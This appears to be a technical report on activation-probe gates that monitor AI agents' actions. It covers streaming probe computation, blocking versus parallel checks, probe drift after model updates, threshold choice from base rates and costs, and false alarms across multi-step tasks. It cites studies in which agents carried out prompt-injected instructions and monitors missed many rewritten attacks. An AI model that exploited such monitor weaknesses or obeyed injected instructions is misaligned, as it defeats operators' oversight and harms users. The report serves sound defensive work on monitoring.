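The overhead was measured in a stress test, not while monitoring agents. Spanioli and David had 48 real GateWatch probes and made synthetic copies to reach 1,000. Most of the other all-layer probes had random weights, which take as many resources to run as trained ones. An operator with one or a few gate probes can expect much less overhead and has little need for GateWatch's compression. A streamed linear probe would probably be enough.

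### Updating an attention probe as the agent writes

If a probe had to reread the transcript at every new token, its computation would grow with the square of the transcript's length. For 100,000 tokens, it would process about 5 billion tokens in total. The attention probe avoids this with the update rule given in the previous section, which follows from keeping a running sum, Z, of the weights.

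When a token arrives with weight exp(s), where s = q·y, and value u, the sum becomes Z′ = Z + exp(s) and a head's average A becomes

A′ = (Z·A + exp(s)·u) / Z′ = A + β(u − A), where β = exp(s) / Z′

Suppose Z is 30 and A is −2, and the new token has a weight of 10 and a value of 6. Then Z′ is 40, β is 0.25 and A′ is 0. Recalculating the average from every token would give the same result.

The weights can become too large for a computer to store, since a standard 32-bit number overflows at about exp(89). Kramár and colleagues therefore store ℓ, the logarithm of Z, and update it with

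ℓ′ = m + log(exp(ℓ − m) + exp(s − m)), where m is the larger of ℓ and s

Neither exponent can now be positive, so nothing overflows. The new token's share is β = exp(s − ℓ′).

A rolling attention probe needs slightly more storage than an ordinary one, which keeps two numbers per head. The rolling probe stores the weights and values of the last 10 tokens, or about 200 numbers for 10 heads, plus the highest result so far. This method works because q stays fixed after training, so a token's weight doesn't depend on later tokens. It wouldn't work for a probe with several layers of attention.

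So a gate's score is almost ready when the agent finishes writing a tool call, with only the last token left to process. But Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on prompts, so they have no timings for tool calls.

### Holding an action or checking it in parallel

A check that uses more computation doesn't always make the agent wait longer. A human reviewer uses almost no computation but may keep an agent waiting for hours. A large classifier on separate hardware may use a lot of computation without delaying the agent, if the agent can act before the classifier answers.

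A blocking gate holds each action until the check clears it. A parallel check starts at the same time as the action, so it can't prevent anything the action does before the check finishes. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds to write each tool call, each call takes 2 seconds to run, and a language model takes 1 second to check it. A task with 20 actions takes 160 seconds with a blocking gate and 140 seconds with a parallel check, but with the parallel check each action has already run for a second when the result arrives.

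Checking in parallel saves much less time with a probe. If the probe took a millisecond to finish its score, a blocking gate would add only 0.02 seconds to the whole task. The choice between blocking and parallel checking therefore matters mainly for the slower reviewer that receives the probe's alarms. Running the probe may also slow the agent's writing slightly, as in the GateWatch test, whether or not the gate blocks.

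In Cunningham and colleagues' chatbot safeguard, a flag during a reply blocks all the text that follows, but the user may already have read the earlier part. This may be acceptable if the dangerous details come later. A late flag can be a bigger problem for an agent, because a single action can do all its damage at once.

Some actions are practically impossible to undo:

- An email or a public post may have readers within seconds.
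- Data sent to an outside server is beyond the operator's control, and so is a leaked password, although the operator can change the password.
- A payment may be recoverable, but only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.
- Deleting or overwriting a file is permanent if there is no backup.

Running tests in an isolated environment or editing a file under version control is usually easy to reverse. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent, but it may expose the agent to planted instructions or to secrets that it can leak later. A parallel check can still prevent the leak if it finishes before the agent sends anything.

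One reasonable design is to check reversible actions in parallel but hold every irreversible action until all outstanding checks have finished. This requires classifying each action, which is easy for an email tool but hard for a general command line because it can do almost anything. The gate should hold any action it can't classify.

### The cost of training and retraining

Training a probe also takes computation. Cunningham and colleagues labelled their probe's training examples with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which takes much more computation to run than the probe. Using more than about a quarter of the full dataset did not improve the probe.

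Training an attention probe on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training one on short prompts. The activations from prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. Their rolling attention probe avoids this extra cost at every retraining because it needs only short training prompts.

Kramár and colleagues recommend saving a single-layer probe's activations to disk and reusing them while trying out designs. Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend generating activations during training. Kramár and colleagues think the advice differs because Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads many layers, which multiplies the storage needed.

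### How probes go stale when the model changes

A text classifier can often keep working when the agent's model changes, but a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the same probes again.

Some updates used quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights, which an operator can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. The probes classified prompts, not agent actions. They checked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or the difference between requests a model should refuse and safe ones that resemble them.

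Each test in the table is one combination of model, probe target, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | 840 | 0.8% to 3.3%, depending on the family | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

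Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes for refusal in 8%.

The damage was greater at the low false-positive rates that a gate needs. The high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. For harmful requests, AUROC fell by 0.024 and recall by 10 points. These recall figures assume that the operator resets the threshold after the update to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the false-positive rate may change as well.

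Fine-tuning usually preserves the information a probe needs but changes the direction that encodes it. In 42 tests, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found an easier repair that requires no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a transformation that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The operator then applies the original probe to the transformed activations.

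This repair succeeded in all 111 tests that needed it, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70, which is a low standard for a gate. Typical results were much better. For personal information, the repaired probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. An operator would still need to check the false-positive rate and probably set a new threshold.

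The problem may be worse for probes applied to an agent's output. In a small comparison of 12 tests, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Duan's updates also left each model's architecture unchanged, whereas a new model with a different number of layers or a different width would normally need a new probe.

When Spanioli and David moved GateWatch probes from their reference software to vLLM without changing the model, 14 of 7,014 predictions (0.2%) changed, probably because of rounding. Not all of those changes would be false alarms, and a linear probe might behave differently. But if a gate may stop only one in 100,000 legitimate actions, even a few extra false alarms could put it over that limit, so an operator should set its threshold using scores from the same software that will run the agent.

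## Choosing a threshold from base rates and the cost of each error

Lowering a gate's threshold catches more harmful tasks but also stops more legitimate ones. The best setting depends on how common harmful tasks are and how serious each kind of error is, neither of which the probe measures.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful given its score, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful case. An alarm costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Letting the case through costs p · C_FN on average. The alarm is therefore cheaper when

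p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose refusing a legitimate task costs $10 and missing a harmful one costs $1,000. The gate should refuse any task with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all tasks just above that threshold are legitimate. A company that is worried enough about a harm may knowingly block requests that are probably benign, a practice Anthropic calls a safety margin.

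Even a well-calibrated probe doesn't output p directly. Its scores reflect the share of harmful examples in its training data, which is often around half, while perhaps only one real task in 10,000 is harmful. The likelihood ratio, LR, separates the evidence in a score from the base rate. It is how many times more common that score is among harmful cases than among legitimate ones. If π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

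p / (1 − p) = LR · π / (1 − π)

so the gate should raise an alarm when

LR > (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − π) / π

With the costs above and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 1/100 × 9,999, or about 100. If the probe is perfectly calibrated and was trained on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate cases, a score of s corresponds to a likelihood ratio of s / (1 − s), so the threshold is about 0.99. The usual default threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

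Since real probes are imperfectly calibrated, an operator would normally measure the false-negative rate (FNR) and false-positive rate (FPR) at many thresholds on labelled data. The best threshold t is the one with the lowest expected cost per case:

cost(t) = π · C_FN · FNR(t) + (1 − π) · C_FP · FPR(t)

This still requires an estimate of the base rate. If the estimate is ten times too high, the required likelihood ratio will be about ten times too low. Gao instead describes fixing a limit on false alarms and choosing the threshold that catches the most harm within it. The operator then doesn't have to put a number on how bad the harm is, although any choice of limit implies one.

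### Lower thresholds for fallback and escalation

A false alarm costs less if it doesn't end in refusal, but a correct alarm may also prevent less harm. Suppose that under fallback, the weaker model finishes most legitimate tasks, so a false alarm costs $2. Suppose it also fails to help 80% of attackers. Under escalation, suppose each review costs $0.10, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful tasks but wrongly stops 2% of legitimate ones. Those wrongful stops add an average of $0.20 to the cost of each false alarm.

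| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented by a correct alarm | Required probability of harm | Required likelihood ratio | Score of the ideal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $10 | $1,000 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Fallback | $2 | $800 | 0.25% | 25 | 0.96 |
| Escalation | $0.30 | $900 | 0.03% | 3.3 | 0.77 |

The escalation threshold depends heavily on how often the reviewer wrongly stops legitimate tasks. If that rate were 20% instead of 2%, a false alarm would cost $2.10 and the required likelihood ratio would rise to 23.

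The probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested suit the role of a first-stage filter, since they caught far more high-stakes conversations at false-positive rates of 20% to 40% than at 1%. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

### What a low base rate does to the alarms

The hypothetical company from the first section runs a million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. The table assumes that the gate catches 90 of them. The false-positive rates are per task, so the rate per action would have to be much lower.

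| False-positive rate per task | Legitimate tasks flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Cost of false alarms if each is a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | $1,000 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | $99,990 |

The share of alarms that are right is

π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR)

A gate can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 85% of the alarms are false, but they cost only $5,000, while the 90 harmful tasks the gate catches would have cost $90,000. At a rate of 1%, the 9,999 false alarms cost more than the harm the gate prevents. Escalating the flagged tasks to a reviewer instead would cost about $3,000, and the reviewer would still catch 81 of the harmful ones.

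The table overstates how well the strict settings perform because it keeps recall at 90% throughout. With a real probe, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more harmful tasks through. The results also depend on the assumed base rate. If only 10 of the million tasks were harmful, a gate with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate would flag nine of them and the same 500 legitimate tasks, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

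### Google's weighted error

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a weighted error for their prompt classifiers, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They explain that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, but can accept occasionally flagging a legitimate security question. They also write that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning that attacks are rare.

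These weights combine the base rate and the costs. Minimizing 50 · FPR + 5 · FNR is equivalent to minimizing the expected cost if (1 − π) · C_FP is ten times π · C_FN. A missed attack would then cost about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but only about 100 times as much at 1 in 1,000. Readers therefore can't tell from the weights alone how serious Kramár and colleagues consider a missed attack to be.

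They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. At the same base rate of 1 in 10,000, a weight of 1 makes a missed attack only about 200 times as costly as a false alarm. An appendix gives results for the original weights. For the selected probe, the two versions compare as follows:

| Error rate per prompt | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
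|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

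The threshold may not explain all of the differences, because the weights also affected which of the 100 training runs the researchers kept. If the tasks in the running example had the same error rates as the short prompts, about 1.3% of alarms would be correct with the later weights and 3.8% with the original ones. Neither version would be suitable for refusing tasks without a second check.

The weights also change which classifier ranks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error when missed attacks had a weight of 5, but only the eighth lowest when they had a weight of 1. It has no adjustable threshold in this test, so its error rates were the same under both weights.

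The weight of 2 for hard negatives did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data contained none. It affected only the final test error. Applying the weights to the selected probe's nine published error rates gives a test error of 4.2%, not the reported 2.64%, so the calculation must involve some further step.

The automated search with AlphaEvolve used a different measure, the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 40 on long prompts and 6.7 on security prompts, and 4 for missed attacks. A false-positive rate of 0.5% on ordinary prompts is therefore as bad as one of 15% on security prompts, or as missing 25% of attacks. Because only the largest weighted error rate counts, a probe can't make up for a poor result on security prompts by doing better on ordinary ones, though the measure tolerates a false-positive rate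 about 30 times as high on security prompts.

### Anthropic's fixed refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues instead gave every classifier the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This makes the comparison of attack success rates fair, because no classifier can look better just by flagging more. Their best probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

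The method doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right budget, because it doesn't compare the harm of a mistaken refusal with the harm of a missed attack. The attacks were also a fixed set, so the 1.4% that got past the best probe may understate the success rate of an attacker who can keep adjusting a prompt.

The refusal rate in production can also differ from the rate on WildChat. Two earlier Anthropic systems built from text classifiers, both with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries in their first week. For a service with an unusual mix of users, the production rate could instead be higher than the WildChat rate.

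An average false-positive rate over ordinary conversations can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did, although the probe and the text classifiers had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

In the running example, suppose 1% of legitimate tasks are security work and these tasks receive 90% of the 500 false alarms. The gate would stop 4.5% of legitimate security tasks but only 0.005% of other legitimate tasks. It would stop a security professional who runs 20 such tasks a day about once a day, even though the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%.

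To prevent this, an operator can set a limit for each group rather than for the average, as Gao suggests. The operator can also retrain the probe on harmless cases that resemble attacks. Kale and Vishwanath did this for probes that screen the tool outputs an agent reads. Across six open models, at the default threshold, standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection, and the retrained probes flagged 3% to 16%. These results are for applications included in the probes' training data. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before retraining.

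### How many legitimate cases a threshold needs

A strict limit requires a lot of data to verify. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent legitimate cases. If the true false-positive rate at some threshold is α, the chance that none of the m cases exceeds it is (1 − α)^m. To have at most a probability δ of ending up with a false-positive rate above α, the operator needs

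m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires at least 299, a 0.05% limit 5,990, and a limit of one in 100,000 about 300,000. These minimums apply only if the threshold is above every legitimate score in the sample, and such a threshold may miss most attacks. Multiple messages from the same conversation don't count as independent cases.

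The requirement applies separately to each group that has its own limit. Kramár and colleagues appear to have had only 61 multi-turn hard negatives, which would barely be enough to guarantee a 5% limit for that kind of conversation.

The legitimate cases must also resemble those the gate will screen. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. The choice of benign prompts mattered even more in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), which set a linear probe's threshold using harmless instructions with one or two violent- or criminal-sounding words added. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59%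 of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models themselves refused only 4% of those prompts.

A threshold can also stop producing the intended false-positive rate when the agent's model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), ordinary model updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely moved, so checking AUROC missed most of the failures. Setting a new threshold on known benign examples restored the intended rate. Estimating the threshold from live traffic was less reliable because the share of harmful traffic can change and an attacker can send requests designed to distort the estimate.

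### Probes and text classifiers at strict false-positive rates

Because a probe takes little compute, it may be worth using even if it misses more than a text classifier. How much more it misses depends on the test, and AUROC is a poor guide. Gao tested monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text. On high-stakes inputs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positive cases when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 74% when they were limited to 10%.

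*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes and text classifiers on prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Because recall at a single false-positive rate was too noisy for this comparison, they used AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

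The best probes' performance fell between that of two text classifiers that needed about 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier, which needed 0.6%. The harmless test prompts included many borderline ones, so false-positive rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

The gap was clearer in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best language model's detection rate for high-stakes conversations was 12 percentage points higher than the best probe's. However, the probes did better at this false-positive rate than language models with a billion parameters and a fine-tuned model with 12 billion.

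Mishra and colleagues ran a harder test on 15 open models, using 2,248 prompts whose wording made harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. All the classifiers in the table learned from the same 4,000 examples, except Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety model. The probes read the activation at the last token of the request.

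| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | not applicable | 32.1% |
| Text embedding with logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Text embedding with a small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

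A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, much smaller model produces to represent a text's meaning. Classifiers built on embeddings did about as well as the probes. The linear probe and Llama Guard 3 had nearly the same AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts caught was eight percentage points higher for Llama Guard 3. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in its training data, so an operator who tested only on familiar prompts would not have foreseen these results.

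A different activation-based method caught 44% of the harmful prompts when it read the activation just before the reply. But the score at that position mostly followed the model's decision to refuse. This makes it less useful as a safeguard, because it is least likely to flag a harmful prompt when the model is about to comply.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) covers 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. At matched false-positive rates, probes beat Llama Guard, Prompt Guard 2 and a Llama model used as a judge on attacks hidden in outside data and attacks involving tools. Part of this advantage may come from information about the available tools, which Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 cannot take as input. Fomin also found that a probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when it was tested on a dataset absent from its training data.

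One reason the two approaches often perform similarly is that activations add no information to the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the original activations help, using small trained additions to the agent's model as monitors rather than linear probes. The monitors predicted whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer. Those that read the original run beat those that read a reformatted or paraphrased copy, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative.

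A probe and a text classifier can make different mistakes even when their overall accuracy is similar. Patel and Wang's *Activation Monitoring* found that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers at low false-positive rates, held up better against deliberate attacks, and made errors that were uncorrelated with the classifiers' errors. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, averaging the logits of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

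## How false alarms accumulate over an agent's task

To meet a limit on the false-alarm rate per task, a gate needs a false-positive rate per action that is lower than that limit. How much lower depends on how many actions a task contains and on whether false alarms tend to occur in the same tasks.

### From a rate per action to a rate per task

Suppose the gate raises a false alarm on each legitimate action with probability p, independently of the other actions. One action passes with probability 1 − p, and all n actions in a task pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the task raises at least one false alarm is

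task rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Actions in the task | 5% per action | 0.4% per action | 0.05% per action | 0.0025% per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 33% | 4.9% | 0.25% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 87% | 22% | 1.2% |

Tasks in the running example have 20 actions, which is a realistic length. The 361 desktop-computer tasks monitored in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) took 6,883 actions, about 19 each. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per action, about 1% of legitimate tasks raise a false alarm, which is roughly 9,950 tasks a day, compared with 100 harmful ones. To keep the rate at 0.05% per task, the company needs about 0.0025% per action, or one false alarm in 40,000 legitimate actions.

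A false-alarm rate averaged over all tasks doesn't show that long tasks are interrupted more often. A gate that falsely interrupts 0.05% of 20-action tasks, the most the limit allows, would interrupt 1.2% of 500-action tasks.

The 0.4% column uses a rate measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The gate there is a language model, not a probe. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by letting the agent continue after a denial and try another approach. The session stops or goes to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If false alarms were independent, it would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20, and three in a row would almost never happen. But an agent's second attempt often resembles its first, so the gate may reject both for the same reason.

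Denials per session are harder to interpret because they include both correct and false denials. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. But a false-positive rate of 0.4% would by itself produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each had about 26 checked actions.

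False alarms also accumulate when a language model checks reasoning one step at a time. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a monitor rejected a whole reasoning trace if it objected to any step. As the monitor, Claude Fable 5 rejected 3.3% of sound traces, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 82.2%.

Repeated checks also give the gate more chances to catch an attacker. If a harmful task contains five harmful actions and the gate has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one action in 97% of such tasks. But if all the harm is in one action, such as emailing a password file to a stranger, the gate catches half of such tasks.

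### When actions are not independent

An agent's actions share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Without assuming independence, Gao gives these limits for the task rate:

p ≤ task rate ≤ np (or 100%, if np is larger)

For a given per-action false-positive rate, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm is lowest when each task has a false alarm at every action or at none, and highest when no task has more than one.

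At 0.05% per action, the hypothetical company's gate raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, however they are distributed across tasks. They affect 500 tasks if they cluster as much as possible, with 20 alarms in each, and about 10,000 if no two occur in the same task. The formula for independent actions gives 9,950 tasks, which is close to the worst case because a gate this strict rarely raises two independent alarms in the same task.

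Clustering helps if the first alarm ends the task, since the other 19 then do no further damage. If each alarm instead goes to a reviewer and the task continues, the reviewer still has 10,000 cases to check. Clustering also concentrates the interruptions on a few users, probably those whose legitimate work looks most like an attack.

Even a precise measurement of the false-alarm rate per action therefore isn't enough to calculate the rate per task. An operator has to run the gate on whole tasks and count how many raise an alarm.

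### Setting a threshold from whole tasks

A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. An operator can therefore run the probe on a sample of legitimate tasks, keep only the highest score from each, and use those scores to set the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for agents. The method works for tasks of any length and any dependence between actions, because it treats each task as one case.

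The previous section's sample-size rule, m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), then applies to whole tasks. Here α is the limit on the share of legitimate tasks that raise an alarm, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the operator needs at least 59 independent legitimate tasks for a 5% limit and about 6,000 for 0.05%. With fewer tasks, Gao sets the threshold to infinity, as do Sadhuka and colleagues, so the gate never raises an alarm.

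At the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample. A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. If the operator uses the r-th highest of the m scores, the probability that the true task rate exceeds α is at most

Σ C(m, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(m − j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of m. The operator takes the largest r for which this sum is at most δ. With 100 tasks and a 5% limit, the sum is 0.6% for the highest score, 3.7% for the second highest and 11.8% for the third highest. At 95% confidence, the threshold is the second-highest score, and only one task in the sample scores above it.

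If five of the 100 tasks are allowed to exceed the threshold, the true false-positive rate may still be above the 5% limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used 1,000 simulated datasets to test thresholds that gave an observed false-positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate stayed within 5% only about half the time.

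An operator with little data can settle for a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares the high-confidence guarantee with one that holds on average over possible calibration samples. By the paper's formula, the average guarantee needs 19 tasks for a 5% limit and 1,999 for a 0.05% limit. However, an operator calibrates on just one sample. If the threshold is set at the highest of 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

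The hypothetical company could collect 6,000 tasks in about nine minutes, but making sure that they are independent and legitimate would be harder. Hundreds of runs of the same script don't count as hundreds of independent tasks. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, a random sample of 6,000 has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful task. If an unnoticed attack has the highest score in the sample, it sets the threshold, and the gate will let through every attack that scores no higher. The limit on false alarms would still hold, so the operator might not notice. A person should therefore review the highest-scoring tasks before the company uses the sample to set the threshold.

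These guarantees also each apply to only one threshold and one population. If an operator certifies ten user groups separately at 95% confidence, with an independent sample for each, there may be a 40% chance that at least one group exceeds its limit.

*ConfGuard* (2026) illustrates the benefit of calibrating on whole trajectories. It monitors agents that plan machine maintenance, and its target was to abstain wrongly on at most 5% of time windows. When thresholds were set from individual windows, the rate averaged 9.8% in a test where every machine ran until it failed. Calibrating on whole trajectories kept every monitor within the limit on both datasets.

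A certified threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the gate catches failures. Sadhuka and colleagues showed this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. They aimed to stop runs headed for a wrong answer while stopping no more than 40% of successful ones. A certified threshold on a verifier's raw scores stopped 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of failures. They then replaced each score with an estimate of how much more likely the scores so far were in a failed run than in a successful one. With this change, the certified threshold caught 78% of failures and stopped 31% of successful runs.

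### Gao's four tests

Gao applied certified thresholds to activation monitors in four settings. Two involve agents, and only ST-WebAgentBench has a score before every action.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Safe cases for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
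| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | One attack scenario, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser task will fail | One task template | 23 |

Models Under Pressure is McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes dataset. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injections, and Gao's monitor took one reading per attempt, just after the agent read the injected text. ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that operate websites, in this case a customer-management program.

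In each setting, Gao compared three monitors, which used the visible text, activations or both. Gao set the thresholds for limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, without using the test results. The table gives the share of safe cases that raised an alarm and the share of positive cases that each monitor caught. A case is positive if the predicted event, such as a refusal or an executed injection, occurred.

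| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models Under Pressure** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| **LASR** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
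| Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Activations, mean | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| **ST-WebAgentBench** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
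| Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
| Both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

For this study, Gao decided beforehand that a monitor should catch at least 80% of positive cases at both limits. No monitor did, though an operator with no other safeguard might accept a lower rate.

The AgentDojo results are the most relevant to gating agents, but also the weakest. A secondary monitor that averaged the activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instructions. The main monitors caught one or two. At the 10% setting they caught more than half, but they also raised alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of safe cases, about twice the intended limit.

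An AgentDojo case counts as safe if the agent ignored the injection in at least one of ten attempts, and as positive if it obeyed in at least one, so 31 of the 82 cases count as both. A safe case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the threshold. The figures above therefore describe an operator who lets an agent retry a task up to ten times. They don't describe a single run, or a gate that prevents further attempts after the first alarm.

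Gao recalculated the results for fewer attempts, with a new threshold each time. On the first attempt alone, the text monitor at the 10% setting raised false alarms in 8.8% of the 34 safe cases and caught 64% of the 14 positive ones. When Gao calculated results for each of the ten attempts separately, the detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%. With so few cases, no single detection rate from this test is reliable.

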